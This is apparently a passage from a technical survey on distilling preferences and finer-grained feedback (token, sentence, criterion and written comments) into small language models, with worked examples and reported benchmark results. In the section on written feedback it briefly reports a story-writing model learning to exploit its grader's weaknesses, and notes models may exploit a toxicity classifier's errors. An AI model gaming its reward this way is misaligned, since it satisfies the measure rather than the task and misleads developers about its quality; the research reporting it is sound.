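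The method of eliciting the teacher's preferences also matters. Without the multiple-choice correction, PAD raised the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model only from 39.5 to 41.6 per cent with the distribution and to 40.4 with one ranking. The correction added 8.0 points to the distribution version, more than twice the gain from using a distribution. This is probably because a choice between visible alternatives reflects quality better than the likelihood of the text does.

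The results do not show that the smallest students gain most from finer feedback. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma teacher, PAD beat DPO by 3.9 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter student, 5.9 for the 2-billion one and 2.5 for the 3-billion one. The three students also come from different model families. The smallest gains from the distribution are within the sampling error of a test with 805 prompts.

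More responses per prompt helped too. The Gemma student's win rate rose from 49.4 per cent with four responses to 52.7 per cent with twelve. Twelve responses have about 479 million possible rankings, so Gu and colleagues split them into three rounds of four, which also let the student write new responses between rounds. The three rounds took 42 GPU-hours, compared with 53 for handling all twelve at once.

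### Scoring the student's own tokens

A student that learns only from a teacher's responses never sees the teacher recover from the student's mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this with watching a grandmaster play from positions that a beginner rarely reaches. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher scores each of its tokens. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, from 2026, defines the token-level reward as

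log π_T(y_t|s_t) − log π_S(y_t|s_t)

where π_S is the student. The reward is positive if the teacher considers the token more likely than the student does. Averaged over the student's own responses, it equals minus the KL divergence from student to teacher, known as the reverse KL, so raising the reward brings the student closer to the teacher.

Suppose the student answers "The Moon does not rotate". The probabilities below are invented.

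| Token | Student | Teacher | Reward | Relative size of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 60% | 60% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Moon | 90% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| does | 50% | 10% | −1.61 | 0.80 |
| not | 80% | 70% | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| rotate | 60% | 30% | −0.69 | 0.28 |

A single reward for the response would be −2.38, which would not show that most of the problem was in "does". The final column follows *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which derives that the size of an update is proportional to the absolute gap in log probability times (1 − the student's probability of the token).

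Ordinary reinforcement learning usually gives one reward per attempt. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the number of bits supplied by distillation grows with the length of the response, while the number supplied by reinforcement learning stays roughly constant. This counts all the feedback the student receives, but much of it may be redundant. In the example, two of the five rewards are nearly zero.

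Even the feedback for one token can be coarse or fine. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes three versions. The table lists them and adds the number of teacher probabilities each needs for a 1,000-token response with a vocabulary of 150,000.

| Version | What the teacher scores at each position | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | Every token | 150 million |
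| Top k, with k = 16 | The 16 tokens the student considers most likely | 16,000 |
| Sampled token | The token the student wrote | 1,000 |

The most common version is also the coarsest and uses only the sampled token. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) points to the bandwidth and storage that full distributions require, and *Muted Distillation* (2026) uses the sampled token because the full calculation does not fit in memory during training. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the top 16 tokens. With the same teacher, the sampled token gives the same update on average as the full distribution, so using the full distribution mainly reduces noise, as graded labels do in Liu and colleagues' theory. The top-k version drops the remaining tokens, so it can introduce some bias.

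### Results for Qwen3 and other students

The best-known comparison comes from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of models from Alibaba. After pretraining, the large models went through four stages of training, including two of reinforcement learning. The lightweight models, the smallest of which has 0.6 billion parameters, went through a shorter process. They first learned from responses by larger Qwen3 models, then generated their own responses and learned to match a larger model's token probabilities on them.

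On the 8-billion-parameter model, on-policy distillation reached 74.4 per cent on AIME 2024, against 67.6 per cent for reinforcement learning, a difference of about two of the competition's 30 problems. Distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning took 17,920. In preliminary experiments, distillation also made the small models more likely to solve a problem at least once in 64 attempts, so they had not simply become more consistent at problems they could already solve.

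The two runs in this comparison differ in their source of knowledge as well as in the granularity of their feedback. The reinforcement learning run received feedback on whether answers were right, whereas the distillation run had access to a stronger model that could already solve many of the problems. A fairer test of granularity would give the student only the sum of the teacher's token rewards. The saving in GPU-hours also depends on already having a trained teacher. Competition mathematics has checkable answers, so the result may not carry over to preferences about open-ended writing.

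PAD's baselines include a small test of on-policy distillation. MiniLLM, an early form of the method, trains the student on its own responses with the reverse KL. With the same 9-billion-parameter teacher, it raised the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's length-controlled win rate from 39.5 to 43.0 per cent, slightly below DPO's 43.8. Conventional distillation, which matched the teacher's probabilities on fixed responses, reached 41.7. The three methods ranked in the same order on Llama.

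Feedback on every token thus did no better than one binary label per prompt. However, MiniLLM trains the student to write as the teacher would, while the DPO labels record which of the student's own responses the teacher prefers. Favouring its own best response may be easier for a small student than reproducing the teacher's.

*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) combines on-policy distillation with an idea similar to ADPA's. It trains Qwen3 students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics, using a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The default method uses the initial student as the reference for the teacher's reward. A corrected version uses the teacher from before its reinforcement learning, so that the reward reflects what that training changed rather than every difference between the large and small models. The correction improved results further but required access to an additional model.

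Large developers have also adopted the technique for bigger students. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised teachers, each of which scored the student's responses token by token.

### When the student cannot follow the teacher

A small model may lack the capacity to reproduce a much larger one, and the direction of the KL divergence determines what it gives up. Suppose the teacher divides its probability between two good answers, 49 per cent each, and gives a false one 2 per cent. The student can represent only two distributions:

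| Student's distribution | Reverse KL (student to teacher) | Forward KL (teacher to student) |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Conventional distillation normally uses the forward KL, which heavily penalises the student for neglecting an answer that the teacher gives often. The forward KL favours the student that spreads its answers evenly, although a third of them would then be false. The reverse KL slightly favours the student that gives one good answer nearly every time. The reverse KL may suit small models better, but it makes their answers less varied.

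On-policy distillation can still fail when the student is confidently wrong. If the student gives a token a probability of 99 per cent and the teacher gives it 1 per cent, the reward is −4.6, but the relative size of the update is only 0.046, about a seventeenth of that for "does" in the earlier example. The student also almost never writes the alternatives it needs to learn, so the sampled-token version rarely scores them. Training on teacher-written responses first, as in the Qwen3 recipe, can make these alternatives likely enough for the student to sample.

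In long responses, a few mistakes may also take the student to a point that the teacher would never have reached, where the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide to what would help. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of recent research, describes the token-level reward as surprisingly brittle in long tasks. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues say it is unclear when such dense supervision helps and when it harms.

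The PAD results show no sign that a teacher can be too strong. The 27-billion-parameter teacher was more than thirteen times the student's size and produced a better student than the 9-billion-parameter one. But in PAD the student only learns to rank responses it can already write, so a large gap in ability may matter less than when the student must match every token. Koutcheme and colleagues reduced the gap another way, by having three medium-sized models write some of the responses that their teacher then scored. To measure the effect of the gap, researchers would need to train students of several sizes with teachers of several sizes, once with token matching and once with ranking.

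### Inheriting the teacher's mistakes

A single teacher tends to repeat its mistakes, whereas human annotators often make different ones that partly cancel out over many pairs. If the teacher gives a false answer a 95 per cent chance of being better, a soft label teaches the mistake almost as strongly as a binary one. The ADPA paper acknowledges that a poorly aligned teacher limits what its student can gain. The reference teacher cannot correct such mistakes, because they are part of what preference training changed.

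In PAD, more accurate judgements from the same teacher produced better students. Gu and colleagues collected preference judgements from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma teacher in three ways, compared each set with human preferences, and trained the 2-billion-parameter student on each set.

| Question to the teacher | Agreement with people | Student's win rate, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Is this response correct? | 61.3% | 44.1% |
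| Is this response correct, given the alternatives? | 67.8% | 48.6% |
| Which of these responses is best? | 68.2% | 49.6% |

One person agreed with the human preferences in this test 65.7 per cent of the time, so much of the remaining disagreement may be a matter of taste. Still, the teacher chose the longer response in 65 per cent of pairs when asked which was best, and the student may have learned this preference for length. PAD raised the student's win rate by 17.5 points before correction for length, but by only 10.1 points after it.

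Thinking Machines Lab warns that a student trained on a teacher's responses may learn the teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. This risk is greater for a small student if, as Xu and colleagues propose, factual knowledge takes more parameters than other skills do.

The scoring procedure can make a teacher's errors harder to notice. Koutcheme and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to treat its own explanation of each program as the correct one when it marked the others. This makes the marks more consistent, but if the teacher has misdiagnosed the bug, a student that finds the real one may lose marks for accuracy. In their online version, ties went to the response that shared more words with the teacher's explanation. Checking a small sample of the teacher's marks against a programmer's before training would reveal such errors, whereas comparing the student with the teacher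 afterwards would count them as successes.

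## Feedback on parts of a response, on separate criteria and in words

A single label on a 200-token answer does not show which tokens led to it. Working that out is called credit assignment. DPO skips this step and gives every token in a response the same weight in the update. If the only mistake in a rejected 200-token answer is a false phrase of 5 tokens, the update also pushes down the probability of the other 195.

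Much of this unwanted push cancels out over a large dataset, because harmless phrases appear about as often in chosen responses as in rejected ones. The remainder comes from noise and from features that tend to accompany mistakes. For example, if the false answers in a dataset usually sound confident, the model also learns to avoid sounding confident. Feedback on parts of a response could reduce both problems.

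### One update with and without sentence labels

Suppose a model answers the Moon question with "The Moon turns once per orbit. Its far side is always dark. The same side therefore always faces us." Only the middle sentence is false. A reinforcement learning method such as PPO can reward each sentence separately, with 0.5 for a true sentence and −0.5 for a false one, which gives the whole answer a total reward of 0.5.

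PPO compares rewards with the predictions of a value model, which estimates the reward still to come. If 80 per cent of the language model's sentences are true, each earns 0.3 on average, so the value model predicts 0.9 at the start, 0.6 after one sentence and 0.3 after two. The advantage of a sentence is how far the rewards exceed these predictions. The setting λ controls how much later prediction errors count towards the advantage of earlier text. The table treats each sentence as one step. Its first column of numbers assumes that a single reward of 0.5 arrives at the end and that the value model cannot yet detect false sentences.

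| Sentence | One reward at the end | Sentence rewards, λ = 1 | Sentence rewards, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns once per orbit (true) | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Always dark (false) | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Same side faces us (true) | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

With one reward for the whole response, the update makes both true sentences less likely. Giving a reward for each sentence fixes this completely only when λ is 0. When λ is 1, the opening sentence is still partly penalised for the mistake that follows it.

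The model being trained needs no new ability to use feedback in this format. Training still only raises or lowers the probability of text the model has written, and a separate annotator has to find the mistakes.

### Span feedback in models below 1 billion parameters

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used PPO to test this kind of feedback on two small models. They trained GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) to continue web text without toxic language, and T5-large (about 770 million) to write long answers from supplied passages.

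In the toxicity task, an automatic classifier called Perspective provided the rewards. One version scored only the finished text. The other scored the text after every sentence and rewarded the change:

reward for a sentence = toxicity before it − toxicity after it

The sum of these rewards depends only on the toxicity of the finished text, as the single reward does. The experiment therefore comes close to isolating credit assignment, because it changes the timing of the reward but not what the total depends on. The table gives the highest toxicity among four samples per prompt, averaged over prompts and three training runs. Lower perplexity, measured with a larger GPT-2 model, indicates more fluent text.

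| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward per text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Rewarding each sentence reduced toxicity 1.8 times as much as giving one reward for the whole text and hardly affected fluency, although no text was longer than 48 tokens. The same classifier provided the rewards and measured the toxicity, so both models may have learned to exploit its errors.

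For the question-answering task, people marked three kinds of error. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one. Wu and colleagues therefore made the feedback coarser than the original marks:

| Error | Unit of feedback | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence | 0.3 |
| False or unverifiable | Sentence | 0.5 |
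| Missing information | Whole answer | 0.3 |

One method trains a separate reward model for each kind of error. The last token of each unit of text receives the reward from the corresponding model, multiplied by that reward's weight. Every token also receives the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

This approach produced fewer errors of both marked kinds than RLHF on ordinary preference labels. In 200 comparisons, people judged its answers more complete than the RLHF answers 19.5 per cent of the time and less complete 9.5 per cent of the time. Overall, they preferred its answers in 30.5 per cent of comparisons and the RLHF answers in 24.5 per cent, a difference of 12 comparisons that could easily be due to chance.

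Asking narrower questions may have contributed to these gains as much as marking where the errors were. The reward model for missing information, which judged whole answers, ranked 70.9 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 57.2 per cent for the one trained on overall preferences. Each task used only one size of model, so the results show that models below 1 billion parameters can learn from feedback that marks where errors are, but not that they need it more than larger models do.

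### Step-level and token-level losses

DPO can also use located feedback. A step-level loss compares two versions of one step, given the same earlier steps h:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(s_w|x, h) / π_ref(s_w|x, h) ) − β log( π(s_l|x, h) / π_ref(s_l|x, h) ) )

In the earlier example about the price of twelve pens, h would be "Twelve pens make four groups of three", the chosen step "so they cost 4 × £2 = £8" and the rejected step "so they cost 4 × £2 = £6". Ordinary DPO on the two full answers would give the same loss here, because the terms for the identical opening cancel. The step-level loss differs only when more text follows the mistake, because it leaves that text out.

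Most of the effort therefore goes into building pairs of responses that match until the first error, and the model being trained must already be able to reach that point correctly. The rejected responses in these pairs are near misses by design. In Cai and colleagues' experiments with code, near misses seemed less useful as rejected responses than a smaller model's cruder mistakes.

Token-level methods are designed to find the important words without asking annotators. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (Dong, 2025) describes an earlier method, SePO, that uses a separate model to estimate a reward for every token. SePO then trains only on high-scoring tokens in preferred responses and low-scoring tokens in rejected ones.

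Dong's own method needs only the reference model. It scores each token by

chosen response: log π_ref(token) − log π(token)

rejected response: log π(token) − log π_ref(token)

and computes the DPO loss from the top 40 per cent. A high score means that the reference model already favours the change that the label calls for. If the reference is a copy of the starting model, every score is zero at first, so the method needs a reference that is better aligned.

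The probabilities from the earlier on-policy distillation example show how this works. With the teacher as the reference and "The Moon does not rotate" as the rejected response, "does" scores 1.61, "rotate" 0.69, "not" 0.13, "The" 0 and "Moon" −0.05. Keeping the two highest-scoring tokens would select "does" and "rotate" but leave out "not", the word that makes the sentence false. "Not" scores low because the teacher also expects it after "does".

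Dong trained models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters on 80,000 preference pairs. The table gives the Arena-Hard win rate in per cent, followed by the MT-bench score. (Dong calls the method Selective-DPO, but it selects tokens, unlike the method of almost the same name that selects pairs.)

| Method | Reference or teacher | 0.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 12.1 / 6.89 | 15.3 / 7.35 |
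| DPO | SFT model | 13.4 / 6.95 | 16.6 / 7.43 |
| Token selection | Aligned model of the same size | 14.5 / 7.04 | 17.9 / 7.54 |
| Preference distillation | 10B or 33B model | 20.3 / 7.12 | 24.7 / 7.67 |
| Token selection | 10B or 33B model | 22.5 / 7.34 | 26.9 / 7.93 |

With a reference model of the same size, token selection beat DPO by only 1.1 and 1.3 points, less than the sampling error of a test with 500 prompts. The large gains came with a much larger reference model. Selection accounts for only part of those gains, because the smaller model still scored 19.3 per cent, almost 6 points above DPO, when Dong kept 80 per cent of the tokens instead of 40.

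The gains were about the same at both sizes, so there is no sign that the smaller model benefits more from feedback that points to specific parts of a response. The comparison is limited because Dong does not name the models or report repeated runs. Dong also saw scores fall on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions.

### Labels on separate criteria

Separate criteria let a developer choose between conflicting improvements. Wu and colleagues changed only the weight on relevance and got three versions of T5-large that behaved differently. The percentages in the table come from the reward models used in training.

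| Weight on relevance | Average length | Relevant parts | Sentences without factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% |
| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% |

Longer answers copied more from the passages, which made them more accurate but less relevant. An overall preference label mixes these qualities in proportions the developer cannot see or change. The learner again needs no special ability.

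Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, use conflicts between criteria to decide which pairs to train on. In their setting, each pair has a binary label for just one criterion. Suppose there are κ criteria and the developer wants to maximise the average of their rewards. At DPO's ideal solution, the implicit margin M equals the average reward gap, so κM is the sum of the gaps on all criteria. The gap on the labelled criterion is that sum minus the gaps on the others. Substituting it into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

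loss = −log σ( κM + D ), where D = −(sum of the gaps on the other criteria)

They call D the preference divergence. It is negative when the other criteria also favour the chosen response, and −D then works like the required margin in DPO with an offset. They keep the pairs with the lowest D and train on them with ordinary DPO instead of this loss. Small reward models, one per criterion, estimate the unlabelled gaps.

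Of the Moon responses, A was rated 5 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, while B was rated 1 for accuracy and 5 for clarity. If the label concerns clarity, B is the chosen response and D is 4, so the method would discard the pair. If the label concerns accuracy, A is chosen and D is 1. The pair then ranks higher, but still below any pair on which the two criteria agree.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, as AlpacaEval 2 win rates in per cent.

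| Training pairs | Win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| All, with overall labels | 14.4 | 20.0 |
| All, with one criterion each | 15.2 | 21.1 |
| Random 30% | 14.7 | 19.6 |
| 30% selected by one general reward model | 19.6 | 23.3 |
| 30% with the lowest divergence | 21.0 | 26.1 |

Most of the gain over random selection came from filtering of any kind. Using separate criteria added 1.4 points to the ordinary win rate and 2.8 to the length-controlled one. When Zhang and colleagues created datasets with more conflicts, their selection had a larger advantage over training on all pairs. At the highest level of conflict, their selection gave a length-controlled win rate of 24.7 per cent, compared with 16.4 for training on all pairs.

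Zhang and colleagues attribute conflicts between criteria mainly to poor data rather than to real trade-offs, but Wu and colleagues' results suggest that some trade-offs are real. To learn that accuracy matters more than polish, a model needs pairs that set a clumsy but correct answer against a polished but false one, and this method tends to remove them. A small model might still do better without such pairs if it cannot represent the trade-off. Zhang and colleagues do not test this, because they use their models with 1 and 3 billion parameters only as reward models.

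### What a written comment adds

A written comment can locate a mistake, name the criterion and suggest a repair. Whether it adds information depends on what the developer wants to predict. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analyses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which each annotator gave a choice, a score and written reasons. One annotator's binary choice carried most of the information needed to predict the majority's choice, and the written reasons added little.

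That test favours binary labels, because the majority's choice is itself made up of binary choices. The reasons were much more informative about the strength of the preference, adding about 0.89 bits beyond its direction. Some of this information may simply come from annotators writing "slightly better".

The survey also points out that some methods rely on the model in training to understand the comment, which is a risk if that model is small, while others rely on a separate grader.

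### Using comments to improve a grader

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) give written comments to a grader. The model being trained receives only the grader's scores, so it never has to interpret the comments. In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and a second copy of it graded them. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, stood in for a human expert and wrote a detailed assessment of each story it was given, followed by a score out of 100.

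Training directly on the expert's scores raised the average by 39 points but needed about 100,000 assessments. The next table shows how much of that gain each grader recovered.

| How the grader learned | Share of the gain | Expert assessments |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 8% | – |
| Scoring guidelines based on the comments | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on a small set of comments | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
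| Fine-tuning on a large set of comments | 100% | 3 times fewer |

The story writer gradually learned to exploit the grader's weaknesses, so Ye and Benton periodically collected new assessments and updated the grader. A grader trained on the same amount of data but only on the scores failed much sooner, with overoptimisation starting within 200 steps of every update. A grader trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both.

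This is strong support for written feedback, but the grader trained on comments also wrote out its reasoning before scoring, whereas the other predicted a number directly. Part of the benefit could therefore come from the reasoning rather than from the expert's comments. Testing a grader that writes its own reasoning but learns only from the expert's scores would separate the two effects. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

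They did not test models below 8 billion parameters, but a smaller writer model could learn from a larger grader model, just as a small policy can be trained with a larger reward model.

### Learning from the model's own reading of a comment

In self-distillation from feedback, the model in training must understand the comment itself. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, let a model answer a prompt x, collect feedback f on the answer, and then run the same model again with f added to the prompt. The second run generates nothing. It only recalculates the probability of each token in the original answer. Training moves the model without the feedback towards the model with it by minimising

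sum over t of KL( π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π(·|x, f, y_<t) )

where y_<t is the answer up to that point and the second distribution stays fixed during the update. The advantage of a token is the log of its probability with the feedback divided by its probability without it. This resembles on-policy distillation, but the teacher is the student with extra information.

The next table illustrates the method with the sentence "The Moon does not rotate" and the comment "The Moon does rotate, once per orbit." It uses invented probabilities to compare a model that interprets the comment correctly with one whose probabilities depend mostly on the words in it.

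| Token | Without the comment | With it, understood | Advantage | With it, misunderstood | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| does | 50% | 10% | −1.61 | 48% | −0.04 |
| not | 80% | 20% | −1.39 | 85% | +0.06 |
| rotate | 60% | 50% | −0.18 | 75% | +0.22 |

For the model that can interpret the comment, the update mainly affects the two words that lead to the mistake. For the other model, the update makes the false claim slightly more likely, because the comment contains the word "rotate". Both models receive the same comment, so limited ability reduces how much of its information reaches training.

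The main results come from 131 programming problems, with error messages and failed tests as feedback. If the model had already solved a problem in another attempt, it was also given that solution. Hübotter and colleagues compared the method with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers and gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average.

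| Model | Self-distillation compared with GRPO |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Worse |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Better |
| Smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.6B | Slightly better |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.8% of problems solved, against 41.2% |

The advantage grew with model size within each family, as expected if larger models make better use of feedback in their prompts. But size alone does not determine the result, since the method did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and no worse on a newer model less than half that size.

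Combining GRPO with self-distillation helped the smallest model. With 90 per cent of the weight on GRPO's advantage and 10 per cent on self-distillation's, Qwen3-0.6B did significantly better than with self-distillation alone, while larger models did slightly worse. A simple reward for passing the tests thus remains useful when a model cannot reliably interpret the feedback.

Hübotter and colleagues also tested the content of the feedback separately from its location, by averaging the token advantages over each answer to remove all information about where the mistake was. On the 8-billion-parameter model, training with the averaged advantages still beat GRPO, and restoring the separate token advantages improved results further. Both the content and the location of the feedback therefore helped, at least at that size.

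The written error messages contributed less than the headline result suggests. After 60 training steps, the model solved 39.9 per cent of problems when it learned from error messages alone, 42.6 per cent when it learned from its own earlier solutions alone and 48.3 per cent when it learned from both. All of these tasks have checkable answers, and Hübotter and colleagues leave open whether the method works for open-ended writing.

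*MulFeRL (2026)* requires even more of the model in training, which must write a new answer in response to GPT-4o's criticism. A model that can recognise its mistake but cannot write a better answer would gain little, whereas self-distillation needs only a shift in probability away from the mistake. On nine very hard programming problems, Qwen3-8B almost never succeeded when it first read the feedback, but repeated self-distillation found a solution in 53.2 per cent of cases. Sampling the original model the same number of times found one in 41.5 per cent.

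Before training a small model, a developer can check whether it can use written comments. The check needs a few dozen answers, each with a comment and its false words marked. If adding the comment to the prompt lowers the probability of the marked words much more than that of the other words, self-distillation has a signal to train on. If all the words change by similar amounts, or the marked ones become more likely, the developer would do better to use the comments to train a larger grader.
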